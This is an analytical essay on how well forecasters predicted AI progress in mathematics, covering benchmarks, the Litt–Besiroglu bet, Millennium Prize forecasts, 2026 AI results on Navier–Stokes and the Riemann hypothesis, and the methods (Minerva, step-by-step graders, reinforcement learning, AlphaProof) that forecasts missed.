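*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a new benchmark, tested five AI systems on 68 of Paul Erdős's conjectures that were still open in August 2026. The systems had to prove or disprove the conjectures in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, solved two, or 3%. FrontierMath's first record was 2%, and a year later the record was about twenty times higher, so a low first score is poor evidence that progress will be slow. Unlike the Erdős conjectures, however, every problem in FrontierMath's four tiers had already been solved by someone before an AI system tried it.

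## How far off were forecasts about research mathematics?

Most forecasters expected unsolved problems to take AI far longer than tests with known answers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, the company's AI model. Only days earlier, the median forecast on Metaculus had been 2035, as Häggström notes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026). Most forecasts about less famous research were also too late, but a few people, mainly at AI companies, named dates that were almost exactly right.

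### Litt's bet

In March 2025 Daniel Litt, the Toronto mathematician who later urged caution about the Olympiad gold, bet that AI would not be able to write papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, by 2030. He bet against Tamay Besiroglu, who in 2022 had joined Barnett in a losing bet against fast progress. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Besiroglu put up $250 and Litt $750. At those stakes, Litt would come out ahead on average only if AI had less than a 25% chance of success.

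Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, set the terms of a Manifold market. For the answer to be yes, the best AI models of March 2030 had to be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the 2025 *Annals*, using up to $100,000 of computing per paper and no detailed mathematical guidance from people. They had to be able to succeed repeatedly, but one autonomous proof of something like the Riemann hypothesis would also count. Litt would be the judge, although he had money at stake. He wrote in the comments that the budget roughly matched the cost of having a top mathematician write such a paper, and that he would lean towards Besiroglu if the outcome was unclear.

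The condition that AI work alone was central to Litt's side of the bet. He had told Besiroglu that AI was quite likely to contribute to an *Annals*-level paper by 2030 but quite unlikely to produce one on its own. He expected AI to produce high-quality research within a couple of decades. In the July 2025 remarks that Willison quoted, Litt also listed consistency, unclear rewards and the long context that research demands as obstacles.

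Traders on Manifold were less sceptical. Several bought at prices between 50% and 56%, and by April 2026 the price was 63%. With a little over four years to go, one dissenter put the chance in single digits, arguing that public models kept making serious mistakes on any non-standard question. The dissenter thought AI would need a completely different approach, perhaps a full integration with Lean.

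In February 2026 Litt wrote "I now expect to lose this bet", in a statement that Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* reproduces. He thought he had misjudged existing models as well as future ones. Barnett had discovered much the same thing about MATH in 2022. Litt still wondered whether a model could come up with a new technique, make an interesting definition or ask the right question, but he doubted that any part of mathematical research was in principle beyond machines' ability.

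Earlier in 2026 Litt had told Nature that he was puzzled by how little AI had discovered, given that its knowledge of mathematics was superhuman and it never got tired. According to the same article, current models could write proofs of three or four pages at most, although Google was testing better models internally.

By early August Litt had conceded, less than eighteen months into a five-year bet. OpenAI had announced on 1 August that its Astra model had produced significant new results on several long-standing problems. No AI-written paper had yet appeared in the *Annals*, so Litt, like Barnett before him, conceded based on a forecast.

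Litt told Be Giant about two mistakes he had made. He had expected AI to do mathematics in a more human way, so that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. In fact, AI's good work covered only a small part of what mathematicians do. He had also reasoned in 2025 that a person who knew everything the models knew would be doing excellent mathematics, so the models must lack some important abilities. Some of those abilities turned out to be easier to acquire than he expected, and the models were strong enough in other ways to do without the rest.

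### What AI could do in early 2026

Litt's February statement followed the results of a test called First Proof. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research. The eleven mathematicians knew the answers but had never made them public, and they kept them encrypted while companies, academics and amateurs spent a week on the problems, so a model couldn't succeed by remembering a published solution.

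The AI systems together solved at least six of the ten problems, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. The organisers found some of the submitted solutions nearly impossible to check, and they couldn't always tell how much the AI had relied on guidance from mathematicians. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* concluded that AI "is not about to replace mathematicians", which was a fair assessment in February but would have been a poor forecast for September.

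The organisers tightened the rules for the second round, in June. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes how they tested and graded four systems themselves: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three programs that academic teams had built around publicly available models. The best system got six or seven of the ten new problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

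The June result of six or seven out of ten is probably much better than the February result of six, although nobody matched the two sets of problems for difficulty. The June figure is for a single system, while the February figure pools the successes of everyone who entered, some of them with human help. In both rounds, the people who set the questions had already answered them, so the test was closer to everyday research than to the famous problems that had defeated mathematicians for generations.

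### The panel's Millennium Prize forecast

In mid-2025 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the survey project that Murphy and colleagues describe, asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert gave probabilities of 10%, 20% and 60%. For 2030, the panel's superforecasters gave almost the same probability as the experts, at 20.5% compared with 20.4%.

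The rules made the question harder than it sounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains them in an interview with Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel. AI counts as having substantially assisted if five mathematicians in the relevant field would agree that its part of the solution was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without AI. The problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognizes the solution, which requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians.

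Because of the two-year wait, AI could succeed by the end of 2027 only if somebody published a solution by the end of 2025, a few months after the panel answered. Mayland therefore gave 2% for 2027. For the 2030 question the publication deadline is the end of 2028, and for the 2040 question it is the end of 2038. These dates assume that the institute rules promptly, but in the only case so far, the Poincaré conjecture, the award came seven years after publication.

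Mayland gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median, and 80% for 2040. He started from the history of the seven problems, which were roughly a century old on average. Mathematicians had solved one, which suggested slow progress. Scores on benchmarks such as FrontierMath seemed relevant to him, but he couldn't say how relevant, because a Millennium problem demands deep thought over a very long time. He also considered Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse.

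The biggest influence on Mayland's forecast was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said at the beginning of 2025 that the company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem. Later press reports suggested that Hassabis meant the Navier–Stokes problem. Mayland had to decide whether Hassabis's remark was a sober estimate or publicity. He was surprised that other panellists had not given it more weight, though he thought the institute's rules might have lowered their forecasts.

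Another explanation is that many experts probably overlooked the two-year wait and were estimating when AI would produce a solution. Their 10% forecast for 2027 was much too high for an event that, under the rules, required publication by the end of 2025. If so, they gave a 10% chance to something that happened in 2026, and their 20% for 2030 reflected an expectation of slow progress in AI rather than slow procedure at the institute.

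When asked how he might be wrong, Mayland said he was more likely to be underestimating progress than overestimating it. A forecaster who believes this should usually raise the forecast until both errors seem equally likely.

Taken literally, the low forecasts for 2030 could still prove right. By early December 2026 the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided what to do about the Riemann hypothesis. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the prize rules predate AI, according to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*. If the institute took as long as it did over the Poincaré conjecture, it would not recognise a solution published in 2026 until 2033.

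### What happened in 2026

The first of the year's famous results came in May. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and he offered $300, later $500, to anyone who could prove or disprove his proposed answer. An OpenAI model disproved it. The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) reported that the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called this a "spectacular solution".

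Forecasts about the most famous problems hardly reflected AI's progress. In June, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) still had a median date of December 2035 for an AI system to solve a Millennium problem unaided and have the proof published in a journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a 26.5% chance that this would happen before 2030. In July, the crowd's median date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still in the 2040s.

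That month Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, which Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 had found. The conjecture, from the 1930s, says roughly that if a transformation given by polynomials passes a simple test for being reversible at every point, then polynomials can also reverse it as a whole. The headline of Roytburg (2026), *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, suggests the mood.

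Days after conceding the bet, Litt (2026) complained in *The End of Mathematics* that the companies kept wasting effort by duplicating one another's results. An internal OpenAI model had reproduced the Jacobian counterexample, and Anthropic had reproduced many of OpenAI's recent results. The duplication also matters for forecasting, because when two companies can solve the same problem within weeks, the first solution is unlikely to have been a fluke. Litt added that some autonomous results had a "last mile" flavour, because the AI finished a problem after others had recently done deep work on it.

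On 7 September Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, released a result on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. The next day OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. This Millennium problem asks whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down under the equations for ordinary fluids, which have internal friction. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes the argument that followed over credit and over how much people and machines had each contributed. In *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, Buckmaster (2026) recalls calling it a "Deep Blue–Kasparov" moment, after the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997.

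If the experts did overlook the two-year wait, this was the event that the panel's median expert had given a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2027. It also came nine years before the Metaculus median date for an AI working alone, though the dispute over credit makes it debatable whether OpenAI's solution would meet that condition.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, each of which, by Häggström's account, solved a well-known open problem. One of them made major progress toward proving the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the zeros of the zeta function, a function that encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. Apart from some "trivial" zeros, all of them lie in a strip extending 1/2 on either side of a central line, and the hypothesis is that they lie exactly on the line. Mathematicians had never managed to rule out zeros in a margin of fixed width at the edges of the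 strip. The October result showed that every zero in the strip is within 3/8 of the line. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) argues that this already had most of the consequences for number theory that a full proof would have.

Between July and mid-November, the median Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis moved from the 2040s to 2035. The September and October results are the obvious reason. A forecaster who took them as evidence of much faster progress had grounds to bring the date forward by much more than five or ten years.

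### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17.4 million lines of Lean code. It also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had confirmed every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Alpöge and Buckmaster also released a stronger result on Navier–Stokes on the 20th, but it received much less attention.

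*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge directed Claude to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and look for the right counterpart in the real one. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end of the work.

One step shows how the work was divided. In the 1960s and 1970s, Sergei Stepanov found a way to prove an easier version of the hypothesis, in which functions take the place of whole numbers. His method relies on functions that reach zero several times over at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. The new proof imitates this repetition with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested using a chain of about √X lifts to handle a sum over primes and their powers up to X. Alpöge presents this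 as the line that would astonish other mathematicians.

An expert chose the approach to the proof, so it does not clearly reach the open-problem milestone in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, which ruled out further human input. But the survey didn't require a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and some of the year's other results are stronger candidates for autonomous work. A strict reading might exclude this proof, but it would be hard to argue that such a reading moves the milestone much beyond 2026, let alone to 2050.

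Alpöge's timeline of the work runs from 6 October, when OpenAI's announcements included a relevant result on Stepanov's method, to 16 November. Forecasters therefore had about six weeks between a published clue and the finished proof, though few could have seen how much the clue mattered. Aaronson recalls that at dinner on 19 November someone asked whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was "still several more years" away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more, and learned of the proof the next morning.

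### What people expected of the Riemann hypothesis

A July 2025 snapshot of the Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis survives in a list of related questions beside casens's *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (2021). The median resolution date among 65 forecasters was April 2044, and the middle half of the forecast ran from June 2030 to February 2075. The median was 17 years too late, but the forecasters had collectively given about a one-in-four chance to a date before mid-2030, so the forecast as a whole was less wrong than its median suggests.

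The 2035 figure from November 2026 probably makes the crowd look somewhat worse than it was, because many forecasters don't keep their entries up to date. Mowshowitz also allows for this, but still thinks the crowd's real expectation was nowhere near 2026.

Other forecasts from 2026 put the chance of an early proof a little higher. In February, traders on Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* gave 20% to a proof by people and AI together, 3% to one by AI alone and 75% to no proof. Only 16 people had traded, and the rules required publication in a prestigious journal, so part of the 75% may reflect slow publishing. In June, a larger Manifold market gave AI a 41.9% chance of resolving the hypothesis before 2035, according to Coinrithm, a site that collects market prices.

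Häggström reports that, about a month before the proof, Terence Tao suggested 2050. Häggström's source is another person's post on X, so the date is second-hand, and the post may have left out conditions that Tao attached. Tao's slides from that month, *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), are more cautious than sceptical. In them, he wrote that people with enough computing power could now solve many problems once thought difficult, but that most problems at the frontier remained unsolved "even with massive computational expenditure".

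Tao's caution is justified for open problems as a whole, as GPT-6 Astra's low score on the Erdős conjectures suggests. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tries to correct for publicity by testing models on conjectures drawn at random from those that mathematicians have posed. But a low success rate on random conjectures does not excuse the forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis. With earlier results, a sceptic could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it, but forecasters had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point after the proof, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes.

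AI systems did no better at forecasting the proof. Mowshowitz reports that Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Claude later said its biggest error was failing to consider that someone might be asking because the proof already existed.

Claude's forecast of 0.05% was too low even by the standards of the crowd. If the chance of a proof were the same every day and the median date were the middle of 2035, the chance for any 40 days would be about 0.9%. That is about 18 times Claude's figure and above the level that Claude had ruled out. The logarithmic penalty is 7.6 for a forecast of 0.05% and 4.7 for one of 0.9%. Claude had treated a short window as grounds for near-certainty that no proof would appear, in a year when famous problems had been solved every month or two.

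### Forecasters who expected faster progress

Hassabis's remark from early 2025 was the best of the public forecasts. He said Google DeepMind "might" be a year and a half from solving Navier–Stokes, which would have meant mid-2026. The solution came that September, though from OpenAI. His remark wasn't a firm prediction, but it was much more accurate than the forecast from the panel, which could have taken it into account.

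The founders of the start-up Harmonic, Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim, had made equally close forecasts even earlier. In a video interview from 2024 or before, transcribed in *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028*, they thought AI might win Olympiad gold in 2024 or 2025 and would solve a Millennium problem in 2028 or 2029. They guessed 2026 for Navier–Stokes, which they called an easy one. Their guess for the Riemann hypothesis was 2029, three years too late.

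Both forecasts came from people who were selling AI, so readers had some reason to discount them. Doing so turned out to be a mistake here, but that doesn't make company forecasts reliable in general. People in the industry had also seen unpublished work, so some of their advantage may have come from better information rather than better judgment.

Some outsiders also expected a quick solution. In January 2025, 182 forecasters gave a 58% chance on Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* The question did not require AI, which made a yes more likely than on the panel's version, but 58% is still far above the 10% that experts gave a few months later. An anonymous commenter on Aaronson's blog reported winning a penny bet that someone would settle the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2027. This is weak evidence, since people who lost similar bets in earlier years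 had no reason to comment.

Forecasters were also right to doubt that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in the short run. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa asked Metaculus users about a solution before July 2025. The median answer was 1%, and no AI system solved one by then.

The table compares the dated forecasts with what happened. For the Metaculus question about AI working alone, the earliest possible outcome is 2026 because the rules require journal publication.

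| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Signed error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 or earlier | Harmonic's founders | Navier–Stokes problem | 2026 | 0 |
| 2024 or earlier | Harmonic's founders | Riemann hypothesis | 2029 | 3 |
| Early 2025 | Hassabis | Any Millennium problem, by Google DeepMind | Mid-2026 | About 0, but by OpenAI |
| July 2025 | Metaculus crowd | Riemann hypothesis | 2044 | 18 |
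| June 2026 | Metaculus crowd | Any Millennium problem, by AI alone | 2035 | At most 9 |
| October 2026 | Tao, second-hand | Riemann hypothesis | 2050 | 24 |
| November 2026 | Metaculus crowd | Riemann hypothesis | 2035 | 9 |

### The reaction in the markets

The proof changed forecasts about other problems. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The price on real-money prediction markets for a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within a week, according to a post by the writer Patrick McKenzie that Mowshowitz quotes.

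A rise from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19. To justify it, a trader who had thought 5% was right would need to believe that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 19 times as likely if P versus NP was about to be solved as if it wasn't. That is a lot to conclude from one proof in a different branch of mathematics. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, but he also thinks the price should already have been above 5%, which would make part of the rise a late correction.

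The prices for other years were not very consistent with one another. Traders gave a 16% chance of a verified resolution in the remaining 37 days of 2026. Mowshowitz thought this was too high, while the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 seemed too low. The problem was still open at the end of November.

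## Which advances did the forecasts miss, and why?

Forecasters mostly extrapolated from published scores, which became a poor guide as researchers introduced several new methods between 2022 and 2024. Language models began to write out their reasoning, developers ran each model many times on the same problem, and companies trained systems on tasks that a computer could grade. Nobody in 2021 could have predicted exactly when these changes would come, but some of the evidence was public, and forecasters' habits may explain why so many people read it as a sign of slow progress.

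### The trend in model size

When Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH in 2021, they also extrapolated how accuracy on it would rise with model size. They tested the language model GPT-2 in four sizes, from 0.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Accuracy rose from 5.4% to 6.9%, or about 1.3 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. At that rate, a model would need 26 more tenfold increases to reach 40%, which roughly matches their published figure of 10³⁵ parameters. They called this impractical and concluded that real progress would require new algorithms.

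They were right that size alone would do little. In 2022 the largest version of PaLM, Google's general language model, had 540 billion parameters and scored 8.8%, only 4.4 points more than a version about a ninth of its size. By the same kind of extrapolation, PaLM would have needed to be about four million times larger to reach 40%.

But 40% was not necessarily far away, as results in the same paper suggested. Some of the models were first trained on about five million exercises, mostly computer-generated. With this preparation, a model with 0.1 billion parameters did about as well as one 130 times larger. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored only 5.2%, but Hendrycks and colleagues couldn't train it on the exercises because their access to the model was limited. So in 2021 it was already clear that training material mattered a great deal, but they hadn't been able to test a very large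 model trained on a lot of mathematics.

Another result in the paper was more misleading. When Hendrycks and colleagues had their models write out a solution before answering, accuracy fell. A careful reader could have concluded that step-by-step reasoning had been tried and didn't work. The models were probably too weak to benefit, since one early mistake can ruin the rest of a solution, but that is a conjecture.

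### Minerva

Google announced Minerva, a very large model trained on a lot of mathematics, in June 2022. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google's researchers continued training an existing model, PaLM, on 38.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. They kept the formulas, which earlier collections of web text had often thrown away.

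At test time, the researchers showed Minerva four worked examples so that it would write out its own steps. They had the largest version attempt each problem 64 times and the smaller ones 256 times, then submitted the most common final answer. This majority voting works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong but usually only one right answer. Suppose a model solves a problem in 30% of attempts, and no single wrong answer turns up more than 10% of the time. In 64 attempts, the right answer will appear about 19 times and the most common wrong answer about six, so the vote will almost certainly pick the right one.

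| Size of model, in parameters | PaLM | With mathematical training (Minerva) | With majority voting as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

For the largest model, mathematical training added about 25 points and voting added about 17. The table doesn't isolate the effect of writing out the steps. The 62-billion-parameter version passed 40% with about 10²⁴ times fewer parameters than the trend line predicted.

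Even the smallest Minerva, without voting, beat the 12.7% that Hypermind's forecasters had predicted for that month. OpenAI's latest public model, davinci-002, also beat it, scoring 19.1% when Lewkowycz and colleagues tested it the same way. The published record before Minerva was 6.9%.

### Choosing the right solution

Steinhardt noted in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* that the 62-billion-parameter version of Minerva found a correct solution to at least 68% of the problems in 256 attempts at each, but majority voting picked the right answer only 43% of the time. A better way to choose among the attempts could therefore raise the score by 25 points without a better model.

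In May 2023, OpenAI researchers published a method for grading each step of a solution in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues). They paid people to mark 800,000 individual steps in solutions written by a model based on GPT-4, then trained a second model to estimate the probability that each step was correct. They scored a whole solution by multiplying these probabilities, so ten steps at 95% each came to about 60%. They generated up to 1,860 solutions per problem and submitted the one with the highest score.

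This system solved 78.2% of a 500-problem sample from MATH. A grader trained only on final answers did slightly better than majority voting, and the step-by-step grader did much better than both. The step-by-step grader's advantage held on recent exam questions that the model couldn't have seen in training. On new problems from the AMC contests for American school students, the system got 32.8% right with majority voting and 53.2% with the step-by-step grader.

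Steinhardt's contest did not count the 78.2% score because the grader was trained partly on MATH test problems. The record for June 2023 was therefore 69.6%, the score without the grader. The step-by-step method also needed a large amount of human labour, which limited how far developers could scale it.

### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Reinforcement learning does not need human graders when a computer can check the results. The system attempts a problem, receives a reward if it succeeds, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to the success. Mathematics suits this training unusually well because a program can check both numerical answers and Lean proofs.

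In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that had learned in this way to produce a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 scored 94.8% on MATH with one attempt per problem, compared with 60.3% for GPT-4o, the company's earlier model.

The results on the AIME, a harder contest used to select students for the American Olympiad, help separate the effects of training and extra computation. GPT-4o solved 9% of the 2024 problems in one attempt and 13% by voting among 64 attempts. o1 solved 74% and 83% under the same conditions, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. Voting helped GPT-4o little because it rarely found the right answer. Reinforcement learning made right answers common, and extra attempts then solved most of the remaining problems.

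OpenAI also found that o1's scores rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. These were two new ways of using computing power, each with its own trend, and a forecaster who tracked only model size and training text would have missed both. The early respondents to the FrontierMath survey, whose forecasts were far too low, answered more than two months after o1 became public.

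Steinhardt's group left reinforcement learning off its July 2022 list of possible sources of progress. The omission did not hurt its forecast, because the list covered only the following year, but it would have mattered in a forecast for 2025.

Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that many of the advances up to May 2026 came from systems based on general-purpose models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude, without any special mathematical training. Christiano had instead pictured a specialised theorem prover winning Olympiad gold.

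### Search with a proof checker

Specialised provers also advanced quickly. Training material had long been scarce because people had written few formal proofs. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues cited this scarcity as a reason to doubt that formal provers alone could reach world-class mathematics, since translating advanced mathematics into formal language by hand takes so long.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which became public in July 2024, got around the shortage by automating the translation. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the process:

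1. A language model translated about a million ordinary problems into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the resulting collection at 80 million formal problems.
2. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement by searching through possible steps, and Lean checked the attempts.
3. Each successful proof became training material, which made the system better at harder statements.
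4. At the Olympiad, AlphaProof invented variations of each contest problem and trained on those until it could solve the original.

A bad translation in the first step does limited harm, because even if it doesn't match the original problem, it is still a precise statement that the system can practise on.

The fourth step, in effect a short course of study on one problem, explains why some solutions took up to three days. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) described the full method in *Nature* more than a year after the contest.

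A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled geometry. It could solve 83% of the Olympiad geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 53% for its predecessor. Gowers, who helped mark the two systems' Olympiad solutions, was well placed to follow the subject, but he said that one of the constructions was "well beyond what I thought was state of the art".

Other teams soon built similar systems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems on the 2025 Putnam exam in Lean. The open-source Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12, as AxiomProver had. In 2024, provers had solved only a handful of 640 past Putnam problems.

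### Steinhardt's forecast for 2023

Steinhardt, unusually, explained his forecasts when he published them, so readers can check his reasoning as well as his numbers. In July 2022, his group guessed how much each of several possible improvements would add to Minerva's 50.3% within a year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he estimated where the gains had come from.

| Source of improvement | Points expected, July 2022 | Points estimated, August 2023 |
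|---|---|---|
| Choosing better than by majority vote | 8 easy to imagine, up to 25 | 0 |
| More mathematical training | About 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, up to 10 | 8 |
| A better match between model size and training text | 4, if anyone tried it | 4 |
| A larger model | About 2, if anyone tried it | 5 |
| More general training text | Not listed | 2 |
| Total | 14 easy to imagine | 18 |

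The score actually rose 19.3 points, slightly more than the sum of the parts. Steinhardt later summarised his expectation as 14 points, but that was his 25th percentile for a case in which a large company tried to improve the score. His median for that case was 21 points, and by that measure his analysis of the sources was accurate.

He also considered the trend since March 2021, when the record had begun rising by about 2.9 points a month. At that rate it would have reached 85% by June 2023. Other benchmarks had tended to jump early and then slow down, so he assumed 60% of that speed and got 71%. He allowed a 12% chance of no real progress, based on how often important papers had appeared. Combining these estimates gave him a median of 71%, which he raised to 73% because the Metaculus crowd was more optimistic. The actual result was 69.6%, so the adjustment made his forecast slightly worse.

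His estimates of the individual gains were less accurate than his estimate of the total. He had expected the largest gain to come from better ways of choosing among answers. Lightman and colleagues gained about 10 points this way, by his estimate, but that gain didn't count under his rules. The largest gain came instead from what he called distillation. OpenAI had trained its model on the model's own correct solutions so that it would write in a step-by-step format. The company did this only to make the steps easy to separate, but a similar technique had raised another team's score on school word problems from 74% to 82%.

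Steinhardt said he forgot that larger models are usually trained on more text as well, and that a new model can be worse in some respects. GPT-4, for example, had less additional training on mathematics than Minerva. His errors in both directions partly cancelled out. The breakdown is also an informed guess, since OpenAI had published few details about GPT-4 and nobody had tested each contribution separately.

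### Did forecasters' habits cause the errors?

Forecasters who expected slow progress rarely gave their reasoning as fully as Steinhardt did, so attributing their errors to their habits is partly conjecture, although some of these explanations have better evidence than others.

Forecasters may have treated a small amount of evidence as a stable trend. In a comment on *AI forecasting one year in*, Evans pointed out that by mid-2021 people had tried only a few models and methods on MATH, which was a reason to allow for a wide range of outcomes. He also suggested that scores in mathematics may be especially likely to jump, because a model that learns to do two-digit arithmetic or simple algebra reliably can suddenly solve many problems. This explains the 2021 error well, but it doesn't fit the forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis, since in November 2026 the crowd had a year of solved problems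 to look at and was still nine years late.

There is direct evidence that forecasters made their distributions too narrow. In the first stage of the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the MATH record in 2024 was 55%. Minerva came within five points of that in the tournament's first month. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts. A well-placed 95th percentile should be exceeded only 5% of the time, but by August 2023 Metaculus put the chance that the 2024 record would exceed the superforecasters' final 95th percentile at about 25%, and the chance that it would exceed the AI specialists' at about 15%.

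But narrow distributions don't explain why most of the errors were in the same direction. A forecaster who is only overconfident should be too high about as often as too low. Some mathematics forecasts were too high, such as those for FrontierMath after o3, but nearly all the large errors were underestimates. A wider distribution in 2021 would have reduced the scoring penalty for missing Minerva's result of about 50%, but it would not have moved the median closer to that result.

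A habit of assuming that little will change would explain why the forecasts were too low. One entrant in Steinhardt's contest recalled that Hypermind's charts displayed the current record, and guessed that this pulled uninformed forecasters downwards. Spending forecasts fit this pattern. Planned Obsolescence reported that both the specialists and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected the most expensive AI training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million, while Cotra expected a run to pass $1 billion by 2025. In the comments, a reader noted that the specialists had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion with the superforecasters. Another suspected groupthink, with forecasters learning to defer to colleagues who had good records.

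Still, the forecasters did expect progress. Hypermind's crowd expected the MATH score to rise more than sevenfold in four years. Open Philanthropy (2023) also cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 settled AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards expecting faster progress. A general habit of assuming that AI would not improve should have shown up there. More plausibly, forecasters expected progress to continue at roughly its recent pace, an assumption that fails whenever a new method arrives.

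Another explanation is that people judged how hard problems would be for machines by how hard they are for humans. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that even 40% on MATH would be impressive, partly because a student who disliked mathematics had scored 40%. But in *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, the mathematics professor Vatter describes sharp peaks and valleys in the models' abilities that look nothing like those of students. The same model may solve a problem that takes people years of study to approach, then make mistakes in basic logic. AlphaProof was similarly uneven at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, where it solved the hardest problem, which only five contestants managed, but failed on both combinatorics problems.

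The 2025 Olympiad is a counterexample, as Vatter acknowledges. The two gold-level models tied with 46 students, who also did well on the first five problems and failed on the sixth. How hard people found the problems was a good guide to which ones AI would solve that year, but a much worse guide to when AI would solve them, because people take years to get from school exercises to Olympiad problems and AI took about three years.

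Forecasters also lacked access to unpublished results, and better reasoning could not have made up for that. The entrant who criticised Hypermind's charts also took part in the 2022 tournament, but skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Forecasters who did not know the score were extrapolating from public results that were already out of date.

### Were the problems easier than they looked?

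After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, some people suggested that AI had solved it sooner than expected because the problem was perhaps easier than expected. According to Häggström, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute granted the point, but replied that if the Riemann hypothesis was easier than expected, finding much more efficient AI algorithms might be too. Häggström regards the original suggestion as mostly a way of avoiding an unwelcome conclusion.

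The suggestion is reasonable about one problem. Mathematicians had no reliable way to measure how hard an unsolved problem was, so a solution gives them some evidence of its difficulty. The suggestion also fits a selection effect, since the first famous problems AI solves are likely to be the ones that suit it best. People who expect AI to solve every other famous problem soon could be overestimating its progress.

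The argument that the solved problems were easier than they looked is a poor defence of the forecasts. Predicting when AI will solve a problem involves judging how hard it is, so misjudging the difficulty is part of the forecasting error. If the argument can be applied after the fact, it also makes every solved problem count as easy. Barnett made the same argument about the MATH benchmark in 2022, and it held up badly.

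Expert opinion before the proof gave little support to the idea that the hypothesis was easy. In 2024 the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that an AI able to prove it was "not one I'd want to meet". That September, Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve it.

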